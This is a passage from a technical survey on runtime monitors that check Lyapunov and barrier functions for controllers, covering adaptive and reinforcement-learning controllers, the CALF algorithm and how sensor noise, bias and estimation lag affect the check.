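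*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) handles a different imperfection. An encoder compresses the state into fewer numbers, and V is a Lyapunov function for a simplified model of those numbers. In the model, V falls to at most ρV per step, with ρ < 1. If the model predicts the next compressed state to within γ and V has the Lipschitz constant L, the real system satisfies

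V(next) ≤ ρV(now) + Lγ.

A monitor can use the right-hand side as its threshold and still give a verdict after one cycle. With ρ = 0.9 and Lγ = 0.05, it would accept a rise from 0.2 to 0.23 but not from 1 to 1.01. If every cycle passes, V settles at or below 0.5. This property is called *practical stability* and is weaker than convergence to zero.

### Falling or level values that never reach zero

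A closed loop can make V fall forever without getting below 1. Suppose that xₖ₊₁ = 2 − 1/xₖ for x ≥ 1, that V = |x|, and that the system starts at x₁ = 2. V is then 1 + 1/k at measurement k, which gives the sequence 2, 1½, 1⅓, …, and the system approaches 1 instead of the goal at 0. An offline proof that V always decreases would fail at x = 1, an equilibrium where V stays the same, but the system never reaches that state, so each measurement of V is lower than the last.

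If V must decrease by at least 1 percent per cycle, the monitor raises an alarm when V reaches 1.09. The requirement also sets a deadline for V to fall from 2 to below 0.01, which is 528 cycles, or about 11 seconds with a 20-millisecond cycle.

A system can also cycle forever without its Lyapunov function ever increasing. Suppose that the state (x, y) becomes (y, cx) in the next cycle, that V = x² + y², and that the system starts at (0, 1). With c = 1, the state alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever, and V stays at 1. With c = ½, V stays at 1 for the first cycle and then drops to ¼. A check for non-increase passes both systems, while a check for strict decrease raises an alarm on both.

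An invariance argument like LaSalle's distinguishes the two cases. With c = ½, V changes by −¾x² per cycle, so it stays level only when x = 0. The next x equals the present y, so V can stay level for two cycles in a row only when x and y are both 0, which is the goal, and the system therefore converges. This argument requires the equations of motion. Without them, a monitor can compare values of V two cycles apart, which fall by three quarters with c = ½ and do not change with c = 1.

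### Rises between measurements

Suppose a weight on a spring has position x = cos 2t and velocity v = −2 sin 2t, and a monitor measures V = x² + v² every π/2 seconds, each time when the weight is at rest at one end of its swing. Every measurement gives V = 1, but between measurements V = 1 + 3 sin² 2t rises to 4 and falls back. Requiring V to fall from each measurement to the next would not reliably catch this rise. If friction shrinks the swing by 1 percent per second, the measured V falls by about 3 percent each time, yet V still rises to almost 4 after the first measurement.

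The repair is a bound on how fast V can change. If |dV/dt| is at most R, then between two measurements Δt apart

V ≤ ½(Vₖ + Vₖ₊₁) + ½RΔt.

Without friction, R is 6 per second here. To keep the hidden rise below 0.1, the monitor would have to measure every 0.033 seconds, about 47 times as often. The engineer has to derive R from the system's physical limits, because the monitor records nothing between measurements. A better V also helps. The function 4x² + v² is proportional to the mechanical energy of this spring and weight, so without friction it stays at 4.

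### Obstacles inside a sublevel set

If the pendulum is released at 60 degrees on the right and there is an obstacle at 40 degrees on the left, V can fall all the way to the collision. The obstacle lies inside the sublevel set for the starting energy of 4.9 joules. An envelope check could prevent the collision by limiting V to 2.3 joules, the potential energy at 40 degrees. But this limit also rules out starting at 60 degrees, even though the motor could brake in time.

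A barrier function can take the braking into account. If the motor can apply up to 2 newton-metres and φ is the remaining angle to the obstacle in radians, braking can remove 2φ joules on the way. While the pendulum moves left, let

h = 2.3 + 2φ − V.

At release, h is about 0.9 joules. If the pendulum coasts, h reaches zero when the weight is about 35 degrees to the right of the bottom. Full braking from that point stops the weight just before the obstacle. A monitor should raise the alarm slightly earlier, when h is about 0.1 joules, because φ shrinks noticeably within one 20-millisecond cycle. A monitor that only checks whether V falls would raise no alarm before the impact.

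Converse theorems exist for barrier functions too. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that a suitable barrier function is sufficient for safety under small disturbances. It also proves the converse, using Lyapunov functions to construct barrier functions for systems that are safe in this sense. As with V, the existence of a valid h does not mean that the h an engineer chose is valid.

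### Resets after a change of goal or mode

V measures progress towards one goal. When an operator sends a drone to a new destination, V jumps even though nothing is wrong. The monitor then has to reset its reference value, preferably to the value of the new V at the current state. Setting the reference to infinity, as at start-up, would leave the next cycle unchecked.

A robot may also switch between modes, such as two controllers, each with its own V. Resetting the monitor at every switch can hide real instability, even if both functions are proved Lyapunov functions. Suppose one mode is the matrix system and the other is the same system with its two components exchanged. Each mode is stable by itself. If the system starts at (0, 1) and switches every two cycles, its distance from the goal grows from 1 to 4.2 within four cycles and keeps growing. The monitor raises no alarm because the active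 mode's V falls in every cycle.

One fix is to make the controller stay in each mode for a minimum time. After 35 cycles in either mode, the state is closer to the goal than when the mode began, wherever it started, so the distance shrinks from one switch to the next. Another fix is to store the value of V each time a mode begins and compare it with the value the next time that mode begins. In this example, the first mode begins again after four cycles with V 16 times as high, so the monitor raises an alarm.

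The engineer can limit the number and size of the jumps in V that goal changes cause. If V starts at V₀, each of N resets raises it by at most J, and a check passes only if V has fallen by at least d, then at most (V₀ + NJ)/d checks can pass. With V₀ = 10, five resets of at most 10 each and d = 0.5, at most 120 checks can pass. With no limit on N, there is no bound, and a system can pursue new goals forever without reaching any of them or triggering an alarm. A learned controller that chooses its own intermediate goals could get a reset in every cycle, so permission to reset should come from outside the monitored controller.

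## What if the controller or the function keeps changing?

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it runs, and the standard Lyapunov function V for such a controller contains a quantity that nobody can measure. A reinforcement learner that keeps training also changes its critic, so the monitor compares two values from two different functions.

### A Lyapunov function with an unknown term

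Suppose that a constant push of unknown size θ acts on a machine whose error e would otherwise die away. The controller subtracts its estimate θ̂ of the push and raises the estimate while the error is positive:

de/dt = −e + θ − θ̂, dθ̂/dt = γe,

where γ sets the speed of learning. Writing θ̃ = θ − θ̂ for the error in the estimate gives

de/dt = −e + θ̃, dθ̃/dt = −γe.

The textbook function combines both errors, V = e² + θ̃²/γ. Its rate of change is 2e(−e + θ̃) − 2θ̃e = −2e², so V never rises. The designer chose the learning rule so that the terms with θ̃ cancel.

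A monitor can't compute V, because V depends on θ̃ and therefore on θ, which is unknown in any system that needs an adaptive controller. The monitor can measure the e² term, but e² can rise while V falls. With γ = 1 and a start at e = 0 and θ̃ = 1, e² rises from 0 to 0.30 in the first 1.2 seconds, while V falls from 1 to 0.60. A monitor that checked e² every 20 milliseconds and raised an alarm whenever it had risen would raise 60 false alarms in a row. The error then oscillates as it dies away, and e² is still rising a third of the time.

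A better check follows from integrating dV/dt = −2e². At any time t,

e(t)² + 2∫e² dt = V(0) − θ̃(t)²/γ ≤ V(0),

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The left side contains only measured quantities. If the engineer knows that θ̃ starts between −1 and 1, then V(0) is at most 1 in this example, and the monitor can raise an alarm when the left side exceeds 1. The correct controller never triggers it. If a programming error reverses the sign of the learning rule, the alarm comes after about one second. Like an energy tank, this check allows temporary rises within a budget.

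Aircraft designers often use *model reference adaptive control*, which makes the aircraft imitate a simulated one with the desired behaviour. The error e is then a vector, and the measurable part of V is eᵀPe, where P solves a continuous-time version of the matrix equation for linear systems. Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík (2020), in *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation*, point out that the usual Lyapunov analysis describes only what happens eventually. They also say the main barrier to using such controllers is that the US Federal Aviation Administration has no formal procedure for validating them. Their method checks offline whether a simplified F-16 model gets close to its target within a fixed time.

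V may also level off above zero even when the system works well. If the unknown parameter multiplies a signal that dies out, the controller stops learning before its estimate is correct. In *A New Characterization of Stable Neural Network Control for Discrete-Time Uncertain Systems*, Hayakawa, Haddad and Hovakimyan prove *partial asymptotic stability* for a neural adaptive controller, meaning that the machine's state converges while the parameter errors only stay bounded.

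### Monitors for NASA's learning flight controllers

The budget check assumes a constant θ, but damage to an aircraft can change θ abruptly. From 1999 to 2009, NASA and Boeing ran a programme on neural networks meant to keep a modified F-15 under control after such damage. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) recounts its history. In the 2003 flights, a network learned in the air how the aircraft's responses differed from those expected, but the controller did not use what it learned. Flights with a network that acted on the controls began in 2006. The network generally improved pitch control after structural damage. With faulty control surfaces, the results were mixed, and the aircraft sometimes tended towards a rolling oscillation that the pilot's corrections sustained.

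Researchers at West Virginia University built runtime monitors for the network that learned in flight, starting with the work in *Lyapunov analysis of neural network stability in an adaptive flight control system* (Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues, 2003). The monitor described in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues) tracks the learner rather than the aircraft. It computes Lyapunov-like functions from the network's current state to determine whether the learning converges.

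*Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves convergence for fixed data and uses the monitor for varying data. A learner with a single weight shows why the proofs do not extend to varying data. If it estimates a coefficient and halves its error in each step, the squared error falls from 1 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. If damage then adds 2 to the error, the squared error jumps to about 4.5, and a decrease check raises an alarm although the learner is working correctly. Yerramalla also derives a method for predicting how many learning cycles a network needs to recover from a disturbance of a given size. An engineer could use this prediction as a deadline. In the example, the squared error should be below 0.01 again after five steps.

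The learner's convergence does not show that the aircraft is safe either, because a network can settle quickly on values from a broken sensor. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues therefore add a *novelty detector*, which draws a boundary around data from normal flight and scores new data by their distance from it. They tested both tools on recorded data from an F-15 simulator, with 20 measurements per second. Five seconds into each recording, either a tail surface locked at 3 degrees or the right aileron lost half its area. The novelty scores rose after both failures, but more for the damaged aileron. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* also uses the size and duration of the novelty to distinguish a transient from a failure.

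According to Yerramalla, setting the stability monitor to detect more unstable learning also makes it raise more false alarms. In the recorded tests, an alarm could not affect the flight, so the tests don't show whether acting on one would have helped.

### Switching between candidate controllers

In *supervisory switching*, the decrease check triggers the adaptation. The system has a finite list of controllers, each designed for a different hypothesis about the machine. A supervising program runs one of them and discards it when V does not decrease as that hypothesis predicts.

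In the earlier machine, the next position is x + u, or x − u if a technician has connected the motor backwards. The list contains u = −½x for the first case and u = ½x for the second, and V = |x| should halve in every cycle. If the motor is backwards and the supervisor starts with the first controller, the position goes from 1 to 1.5. The supervisor then switches to the second controller, without having to measure the motor's direction, and the position falls to 0.75, 0.375 and so on.

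If at least one of the N controllers on the list always passes, at most N − 1 can fail. The state therefore converges, but it may first move a long way from the goal. If each failure multiplies the distance by 1.5, trying nine wrong controllers out of ten increases it 38-fold. The argument also requires exact measurements, because one false alarm could discard the only controller that works. Finally, it requires that the machine not change after the supervisor has discarded a controller.

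### Relabelling the states

When the critic serves as V and keeps learning, its value depends on the weights w as well as on the state. The change over one cycle then has two parts:

V(xₖ₊₁; wₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ; wₖ) = [V(xₖ₊₁; wₖ) − V(xₖ; wₖ)] + [V(xₖ₊₁; wₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ₊₁; wₖ)].

The first bracket is the change caused by the state moving, with the old weights held fixed, and the second is the change caused by learning, with the state held fixed. A monitor that measures only the total cannot distinguish the two.

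A learner can therefore pass the check by giving lower values to the same states. Suppose V = wx², where x is the distance from the goal, and x grows by 10 percent per cycle while the learner reduces w by 20 percent. The growth in x alone would raise V by 21 percent per cycle, but with the reduction in w, V falls by 3.2 percent. After 20 cycles, starting from x = 1 and w = 1, V has dropped to 0.52 and x has reached 6.7. This can happen in ordinary training, because a critic whose initial estimates are too high will lower them as it learns.

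A lower bound on the critic eventually stops the relabelling. If w cannot go below 0.1, the check first fails in the eleventh cycle, when x is 2.9. In general, x cannot exceed 3.2 while the checks pass, because V ≥ 0.1x² and V ≤ 1.

Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko (2022), in *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning*, instead limit the two parts separately. Let x be the current state, x′ the next state that a model predicts, and Δt the length of the cycle. The new weights must satisfy

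V(x; w_new) ≤ V(x; w_old) + εΔt,

V(x′; w_new) ≤ V(x; w_new) − νΔt,

with ε smaller than ν. The first condition limits how much learning may raise the value of the current state. The second demands a fall with the weights held fixed, so relabelling cannot produce it. With V = wx², a growing distance breaks the second condition in the first cycle, whatever positive w the learner chooses. Together, the two conditions make V fall by at least (ν − ε)Δt.

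This version is demanding because the engineer must already have a Lyapunov function, which serves as a lower bound for the critic. Under bounded random disturbances, the theorem guarantees that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the goal. Inside that neighbourhood, the conditions may become impossible to satisfy. The researchers tested the method by having a real TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, park at various target positions. The learner achieved a lower total cost than the hand-designed parking controller with each of five cost functions.

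### The CALF algorithm

The paper also sketches a variant that needs no known Lyapunov function, only a controller that already stabilises the system. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* develops this idea into an algorithm that requires no model. Its critic Q(s, a; w) estimates the future cost of taking action a in state s, so the learner can compare actions without predicting the next state. In simplified form, each control cycle runs these lines:

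```
s = measure_state()
a = action with the lowest Q(s, a; w_ok)
w = weights that best fit the recorded costs, subject to
      Q(s, a; w) <= q_ok - d
      C_low*|s|^2 <= Q(s, a; w) <= C_up*|s|^2
if such weights exist:
      w_ok = w;  q_ok = Q(s, a; w);  apply(a)
else:
      apply(fallback(s))
```

The second line picks the action that looks best under `w_ok`, the last accepted weights. The learner then searches for new weights that fit the recorded costs and meet two constraints. The first requires the critic's value to be at least d below `q_ok`, the last accepted value.

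The second constraint keeps the critic between two multiples of the squared distance from the goal. The lower bound limits relabelling, since an accepted state must satisfy C_low·|s|² ≤ `q_ok`. With a starting value of 10 and C_low = 0.1, no accepted state can be more than 10 units from the goal. The upper bound prevents the critic from starting at a value high enough to allow a very large number of passes.

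If suitable weights exist, the learner's action goes ahead, and the new weights and value become the reference. Otherwise, the old weights stay frozen and the fallback controller acts for this cycle. The learner tries again in the next cycle against the same reference.

The stability proof relies on a fixed drop d, which allows only a limited number of accepted updates. If `q_ok` starts at 10 and d is 0.1, the paper's bound is (10 − 0.1)/0.1 = 99 updates. After the last update, the fallback controller acts in every cycle and takes the system to the goal. The bound on the total time is the number of updates multiplied by the longest time the fallback needs. If the fallback needs up to 10 seconds, the bound is 990 seconds.

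The proof assumes that the fallback stabilises the system from every state in which the learner might leave it, but it does not require an accurate critic or sensible actions. The system would still converge if the learner chose its accepted actions at random, because there are only finitely many of them. Passing a check in CALF is therefore not evidence that the learned controller is stable by itself.

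*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to random systems. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability one from every state, so does CALF. The paper also states a version for a fallback that may fail with some probability, but that proof is less secure because it conditions on the time of the last accepted update, and whether an update was the last depends on what happens afterwards.

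### Experiments with a wheeled robot

Both 2024 papers use a TurtleBot3 that must drive to a target about 1.4 metres away. A patch of bad ground near the direct route slows the robot to 1 centimetre per second. The fallback is a simple steering rule that ignores the patch. In the first paper's simulations, with 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target and achieved a lower cost than the fallback alone. In its best episodes it drove around the patch. A predictive controller with an accurate model and a long planning horizon did even better.

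The second paper compares CALF with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and with SARSA-m, which is CALF without the fallback. The researchers first trained both competitors until they performed about as well as the steering rule. Over 20 random seeds, the share of episodes that reached the goal was:

| Controller | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| CALF | 100% |
| SARSA-m | about 50% |
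| PPO | at most 30% |

The comparison with SARSA-m is the most informative for monitoring because the two algorithms use the same kind of critic and the same checks. Most of the difference between them probably comes from the fallback. The researchers also reproduced the best episodes on a real robot. This shows that the learned routes work outside the simulator, but it does not test the success rate there.

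The theorem only partly explains this result, because the required decrease d was just 0.000001. Even with the smallest starting value that the lower bound allowed, about 0.2, the learner could make almost 200,000 accepted updates before the fallback had to take over for good. At ten cycles per second, that takes more than five hours, whereas an episode lasted at most 500 cycles, or 50 seconds. Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, since with a small enough d and a flexible critic the learner can try any finite sequence of actions without interruption. For a monitor it is a weakness, because the check rules out almost nothing within an episode.

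The paper lists the critic as a weighted sum of the robot's two coordinates and its heading. With fixed weights, this sum is positive on one side of the goal and negative on the other, so it is not a Lyapunov candidate. The constraints hold only at the states the robot visits, and the learner refits the weights at each state.

### Changing the weights on purpose

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, dispenses with the fallback and uses the changing weights to make V fall. This version needs the equations of motion, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The change in V again has a part from the state and a part from the weights:

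dV/dt = ∇ₓV·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∇_wV·dw/dt.

If the state's movement does not lower V fast enough, the algorithm changes the weights to make up the difference. This relabelling is limited because the weights must stay in a bounded set W, and for all weights in W the critic must lie between two fixed increasing functions of the distance from the goal. If V keeps falling at a required rate r(x), which is positive away from the goal, the state must converge.

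The weights can make up only a limited shortfall. With p = ∇_wV, a suitable change exists exactly when

∇ₓV·(f(x) + g(x)u) + r(x) ≤ [p·w − min over y in W of p·y] / τ,

where τ limits how fast the weights may move. The left side is the shortfall, and the right side is the fastest fall in V that the permitted weight changes can produce. Osinenko's stability theorem assumes that this *feasibility condition* holds throughout a bounded sublevel set of V.

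A counterexample in the paper shows that the assumption can fail in a very simple system. Let dx/dt = x + u and V = wx², with w between 0.1 and 1, and let the controller apply u = −2wx. Then

dV/dt = (2w − 4w²)x² + x²·dw/dt.

With w fixed at 0.75, V falls at a rate of 0.75x² and the system is stable. At w = 0.1 the first term is 0.16x², and the second cannot be negative because w is already at its lower limit, so no permitted change in the weight lowers V. The state moves away from the goal.

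The check can even drive the system into this trap. Suppose w starts at 0.4 and the algorithm changes it only as much as needed to keep V from rising. Within 1.4 seconds, w falls almost to 0.1 and the distance from the goal doubles, while V stays level. Raising w to 0.75 would stabilise the system, but the check rejects that change because V would rise at first. The check raises an alarm only when the algorithm can no longer find a permitted change.

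Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The critic had 101 adjustable weights, and the control cycle lasted 2 milliseconds. From all 600 starting states, the pole settled upright and V fell as required, within a small numerical tolerance. An exact calculation proves that the condition stays feasible near the goal, but the proof covers only states within about 0.00000003 of it, so the evidence for the swing-up is purely numerical.

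For 100 starts near the hanging position, the paper compares the method with a predictive controller:

| Median over 100 starts | CALF | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Time to settle | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Furthest distance of the cart | 6.0 m | 1.8 m |

Both controllers succeeded every time. In a separate timing test on six starts, the predictive controller used about 1.7 times as much processor time.

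A variant with a 4-millisecond cycle and a modified control rule passed all 20 of its development tests but failed some tests from new starting states. In one of 300 runs, V broke the decrease condition twice, by much more than rounding error could explain, although the pole still settled. In one of 200 runs of the continuous version, the algorithm found no permitted weight change and the pole did not settle.

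The simulations included no measurement noise, friction or model error. They also did not account for computing time, although the algorithm exceeded its allotted 2 milliseconds in about 0.7 percent of cycles. Noise would probably affect the check most, because V has to fall by only about 0.0000006 per cycle when the pole is at rest 0.05 radians from upright and the cart is at its target.

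## When do noise and estimation errors make the check unreliable?

On a real machine, the monitor has three sources of error. Random disturbances to the system (*process noise*) can make V actually rise. Random sensor errors (*measurement noise*) can give the monitor a wrong value of V. If V is a learned function, its values can be wrong at some states even when the sensors are exact.

### Process noise

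Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that walks towards a target. On flat ground, each step takes it 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 and 0.01 backwards otherwise. The robot reaches the target with probability one, and its distance to the target, V, falls by 0.005 per step on average. But V rises in a quarter of all steps, and a monitor that requires V to fall at every step would raise an alarm each time.

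A certificate for a random system therefore limits only the expected next value of V. If that expected value, given the history so far, is never higher than the present value, the values of V form a *supermartingale*. A rise or fall in a single cycle does not show whether this property holds.

Persistent noise also keeps the system from settling. Suppose the next position is 0.9 times the current position x, plus a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1, and V = x². The expected next value of V is 0.81x² + 0.01, which is lower than x² only if |x| is above 0.23. At x = 1, V falls on average but still rises in 16 percent of cycles. In the long run, the position keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23.

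Yaremenko and colleagues' method has the same limit under bounded noise. Their fallback controller lowers V only when the state is between an inner and an outer distance from the goal. As the noise and the length of the control cycle shrink together, the inner distance shrinks to zero and the outer distance grows without bound.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring V to fall under every disturbance up to a limit that depends on the state. If the push in the example never exceeds 5 percent of the distance from the goal, the next distance is at most 0.95|x|, and V falls in every cycle. A rise in the true value of V then means that an assumption has failed, as in a system without noise.

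Process noise can also hide a real fault. In simulation, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller by 5 percent, enough to break the certificate's condition in every cycle. Three monitors observed the state exactly and accumulated evidence over thousands of cycles, but none raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20 percent, all three detected the fault in every run, but their median delays ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 measurements.

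In a random system, failures can occur even when the certificate is valid. In the barrier condition that Cao and colleagues monitor, the barrier function B is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises. If B starts at 0.1, the system stays safe with at least 90 percent probability. Up to one run in ten may therefore end in an unsafe state without any violation of the condition for a monitor to detect.

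### Errors in a learned V

Cao and colleagues also note that a learned certificate can look sound on its training data but fail elsewhere. For example, if the true function is V = x² and each cycle multiplies x by 0.9, V falls from 0.25 to 0.2025 as x goes from 0.5 to 0.45. A learned function that is 0.03 too low at the first state and 0.03 too high at the second would instead rise from 0.22 to 0.2325 and trigger a false alarm.

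Only the difference between the learned function's errors at the two states affects the check, so a function that is too high by the same amount everywhere gives the same results as the true one.

An engineer can often recognise a flaw in V by repeating the run. The flaw causes an alarm each time the system passes through the same states, while random noise causes alarms in different cycles from run to run. The size of the flaw is harder to determine. Yaremenko and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance how well a chosen network can approximate the future cost, so a critic usually has no error bound.

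### How large a fall can the monitor confirm?

Suppose that each reading of V is off by at most η, whatever the cause. The first reading may be too low by η and the next too high by η, so the measured change can differ from the true change by up to 2η. This leaves three possible verdicts:

- If the measured fall is greater than 2η, V has really fallen.
- If the measured rise is greater than 2η, V has really risen.
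- If the measured change is 2η or less in either direction, V may have done either.

A true fall in V smaller than 2η can look like a rise. V has to fall by more than 4η to guarantee a conclusive reading.

As with an offline proof, some states near the goal are always undecidable. Where V is below 2η, even a drop to zero may look like a rise. The undecidable band is usually wider, because most systems lose only a fraction of V per cycle. For example, if V = x², η = 0.001 and x shrinks to 0.9 of its value each cycle, V falls by 0.19x². This is less than 2η wherever |x| is below 0.10, and the reading is certain to be conclusive only where |x| is above 0.145.

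If the error comes from a position sensor, η depends on the state. A sensor error of up to ε changes x² by up to 2|x|ε + ε². In this example, a false alarm is impossible only if |x| − ε > 0.9|x| + ε, which means |x| > 20ε. A sensor accurate to 0.1 can therefore cause false alarms anywhere within 2 units of the goal. This region would disappear if the sensor's error stayed below 5 percent of the distance to the goal, but most sensors have a fixed minimum error.

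In the earlier matrix example, an error of 0.002 in the second component of x at (0, 1) changes V = xᵀPx by about 1.08, which is more than its decrease of 1.

The same calculation applies to a simulated chemical reactor that Oyama and Durand (2020) use as a test case in *Integrated Cyberattack Detection and Resilient Control Strategies*. Its state consists of a concentration and a temperature, with sensor errors of up to 0.002 kilomoles per cubic metre and 0.5 kelvin. At the simulation's starting state, V is about 76, and these errors can shift its measured value by about 2.3. The measured V would have to fall by more than 4.6, or 6 percent, before a monitor could confirm that the true V had fallen.

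### How often is the check wrong?

Many sensor errors have no strict bound, so the useful measure is how often the check gives the wrong answer. For the system xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ with V = x², an engineer can calculate this exactly. Let the sensor report yₖ = xₖ + eₖ, where the errors eₖ are independent Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm if the measured V rises. The change in the measured V is a difference of squares:

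yₖ₊₁² − yₖ² = (yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)(yₖ₊₁ + yₖ).

This product is positive when both factors have the same sign. From a true position x, the first factor is Gaussian with mean (a − 1)x, and the second is Gaussian with mean (a + 1)x. Both have a standard deviation of √2 · 0.1 ≈ 0.141. They are also independent, because the two sensor errors have equal variance. The probability of an alarm is therefore

Φ(d)Φ(s) + Φ(−d)Φ(−s), with d = (a − 1)x/0.141 and s = (a + 1)x/0.141,

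where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.

With a = 0.9 and x = 1, d is −0.71 and s is 13.4. The second factor is then almost certainly positive, so the probability of a false alarm is Φ(−0.71), or 24 percent. At x = 0.1, both factors often have the wrong sign, and the probability is 48 percent. The table compares this stable system with one that diverges by 2 percent per cycle:

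| True position | False alarms, a = 0.9 | Missed alarms, a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 47% |
| 1 | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 8% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 24% |

At x = 1, the diverging system passes 44 percent of its checks. It triggers an alarm only 2.3 times as often as the stable system, so a single alarm is weak evidence of divergence.

Starting from x = 1, the stable system gets within 0.1 of the goal after 22 cycles. From then on, the monitor raises a false alarm in almost half of the cycles. It is thus least reliable near the goal, where a working controller spends most of its time.

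Each reading is used in two comparisons, so successive alarms are not independent. A reading that is too high makes V seem to rise in one cycle and fall in the next. When the system is at rest at the goal, the probability that two given consecutive checks both raise an alarm is 1/6; it would be 1/4 if the alarms were independent.

### Why faster sampling can make the check worse

The difference quotient, which estimates dV/dt from two measurements a time Δt apart, has an error of at most cΔt for some constant c. This bound, which Yu and colleagues use, leaves out sensor noise. If each reading of V is off by at most η, the noise adds an error of up to 2η/Δt, so the total is at most

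cΔt + 2η/Δt.

The first term grows with Δt and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, c − 2η/Δt², is zero, which gives

Δt = √(2η/c),

and the total error there is 2√(2ηc). A sensor with a quarter of the error makes the best interval half as long and also halves the remaining error.

For the 1-kilogram pendulum with the motor off, c is about 1.5 watts per second. Suppose that the measured state is off by at most 0.001, with radians and radians per second weighted equally. V can then be off by about 0.0085 joules:

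| Time between measurements | Error from the interval | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0.003 W | 8.5 W | 8.5 W |
| 20 ms | 0.03 W | 0.85 W | 0.88 W |
| 106 ms | 0.16 W | 0.16 W | 0.32 W |
| 500 ms | 0.75 W | 0.03 W | 0.78 W |

Friction removes at most about 1 watt from this pendulum, so with a 2-millisecond interval the error can be more than eight times the loss the monitor has to detect. At the best interval, a monitor can confirm the energy loss during the fastest part of the swing but not near the turning points.

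Checking the discrete-time condition avoids the first error because it does not require estimating a rate. Noise still causes the same difficulty, because a shorter cycle reduces the fall in V but not the sensor error.

Slow sampling and estimation errors can also invalidate the proof behind the controller, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns. Oyama and Durand's stability theorem states how much of each a controller can tolerate. Suppose that V would fall at a rate of at least r if the controller had exact measurements, reacted continuously and faced no disturbance. V still falls under real conditions if

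r > L·(MΔ + δ) + L_w·θ.

Here M is the state's highest speed, Δ is the length of the control cycle, δ is the largest measurement error and θ is the largest disturbance. L and L_w bound how strongly dV/dt responds to changes in the state and to the disturbance, respectively. Since r shrinks to zero at the goal, the condition always fails in some region around it.

The theorem guarantees that the true V falls, but the measured V can still rise if the guaranteed fall over a cycle is smaller than 2η. Oyama and Durand say that, under their conditions, sensor noise cannot explain a failure of V to fall, but they also concede that a practical sensor may not detect a slow fall.

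### Lag, bias and camera images

Often no sensor measures the whole state, and an *observer* estimates the rest. An observer is a program that runs a model alongside the real system and corrects the model whenever its predicted sensor readings differ from the actual ones. The correction takes time. Suppose that a gust pushes a machine from its goal at 0 to position 1, that the machine then returns by 10 percent per cycle, and that the observer halves its own error in each cycle:

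| Cycle after the gust | True position | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

A monitor that computes V from the estimated position raises three false alarms while the machine moves steadily towards its goal. It can also miss a machine that is moving away. If the estimate starts farther from the goal than the machine is, the computed V can fall as the estimate approaches the true position.

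Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, include the observer in the proof. Their V depends on both the true state and the estimation error, and it must fall by a fixed fraction in each cycle. V can therefore fall even while the true state moves away from the goal, as long as the estimation error shrinks enough. They trained neural-network controllers and observers together and proved the condition with α,β-CROWN for a pendulum and a drone in a vertical plane.

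This V is hard to monitor because it depends on the estimation error, which nobody can measure during operation. If the monitor sets the error to zero, it tests a different function from the one in the proof. Yang and colleagues also allow for uncertainty only in the initial state, not for continuing sensor noise.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a separate Lyapunov function V_e for the estimation error, with dV_e/dt ≤ −ρV_e. An engineer can use the rate ρ to estimate how long to distrust the monitor after a disturbance. If V_e is a multiple of the squared error and ρ is 10 per second, the error shrinks to 1 percent of its initial size within about 0.9 seconds. A disturbance that the proof does not cover can restart this period.

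A constant sensor bias can cause false alarms even without random noise. Suppose that only the monitor's sensor is biased, reading 0.1 too high, and that the machine approaches zero from the negative side. At −0.05 the sensor reads 0.05, and the reading rises towards 0.1 as the machine gets closer to zero. The measured V therefore rises in every cycle from that point on. If the machine approaches from the positive side, the same bias causes no alarm. If the controller also uses the biased sensor, the monitor can miss the error entirely, as in the earlier example of a sensor that reads 0.2 too high.

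*Changing noise levels* make any fixed threshold unreliable. In the scalar example, increasing the standard deviation of the sensor error from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the stable system's false-alarm rate at x = 1 from 24 to 41 percent. Squaring the reading also adds the variance of the error to the average measured V. This offset cancels while the noise level stays the same, but when the noise increases, the measured V jumps by 0.08 on average.

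Camera images can combine these problems. Poor light may raise the noise level, and a partly hidden object may shift the estimate for many frames in a row. Persistent errors cause fewer false alarms than independent ones because they partly cancel when the monitor compares successive readings. A correlation of 0.9 between successive errors lowers the false-alarm rate at x = 1 from 24 to 1.3 percent. However, the monitor may fail to detect a large, slowly changing error, and it may raise an alarm when the object comes back into view and the estimate jumps.

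Yang and colleagues' method allows the sensor output to be any known function of the state. An image could in principle be one, but the verifier would need a formula for how each state appears to the camera. For the pendulum they verified, the sensor outputs only the angle.

### Measurements altered on purpose

An attacker who controls the sensors can choose the errors. The decrease check tests only the reported values, so an attacker who also knows V can pass it by reporting a sequence of values along which V decreases.

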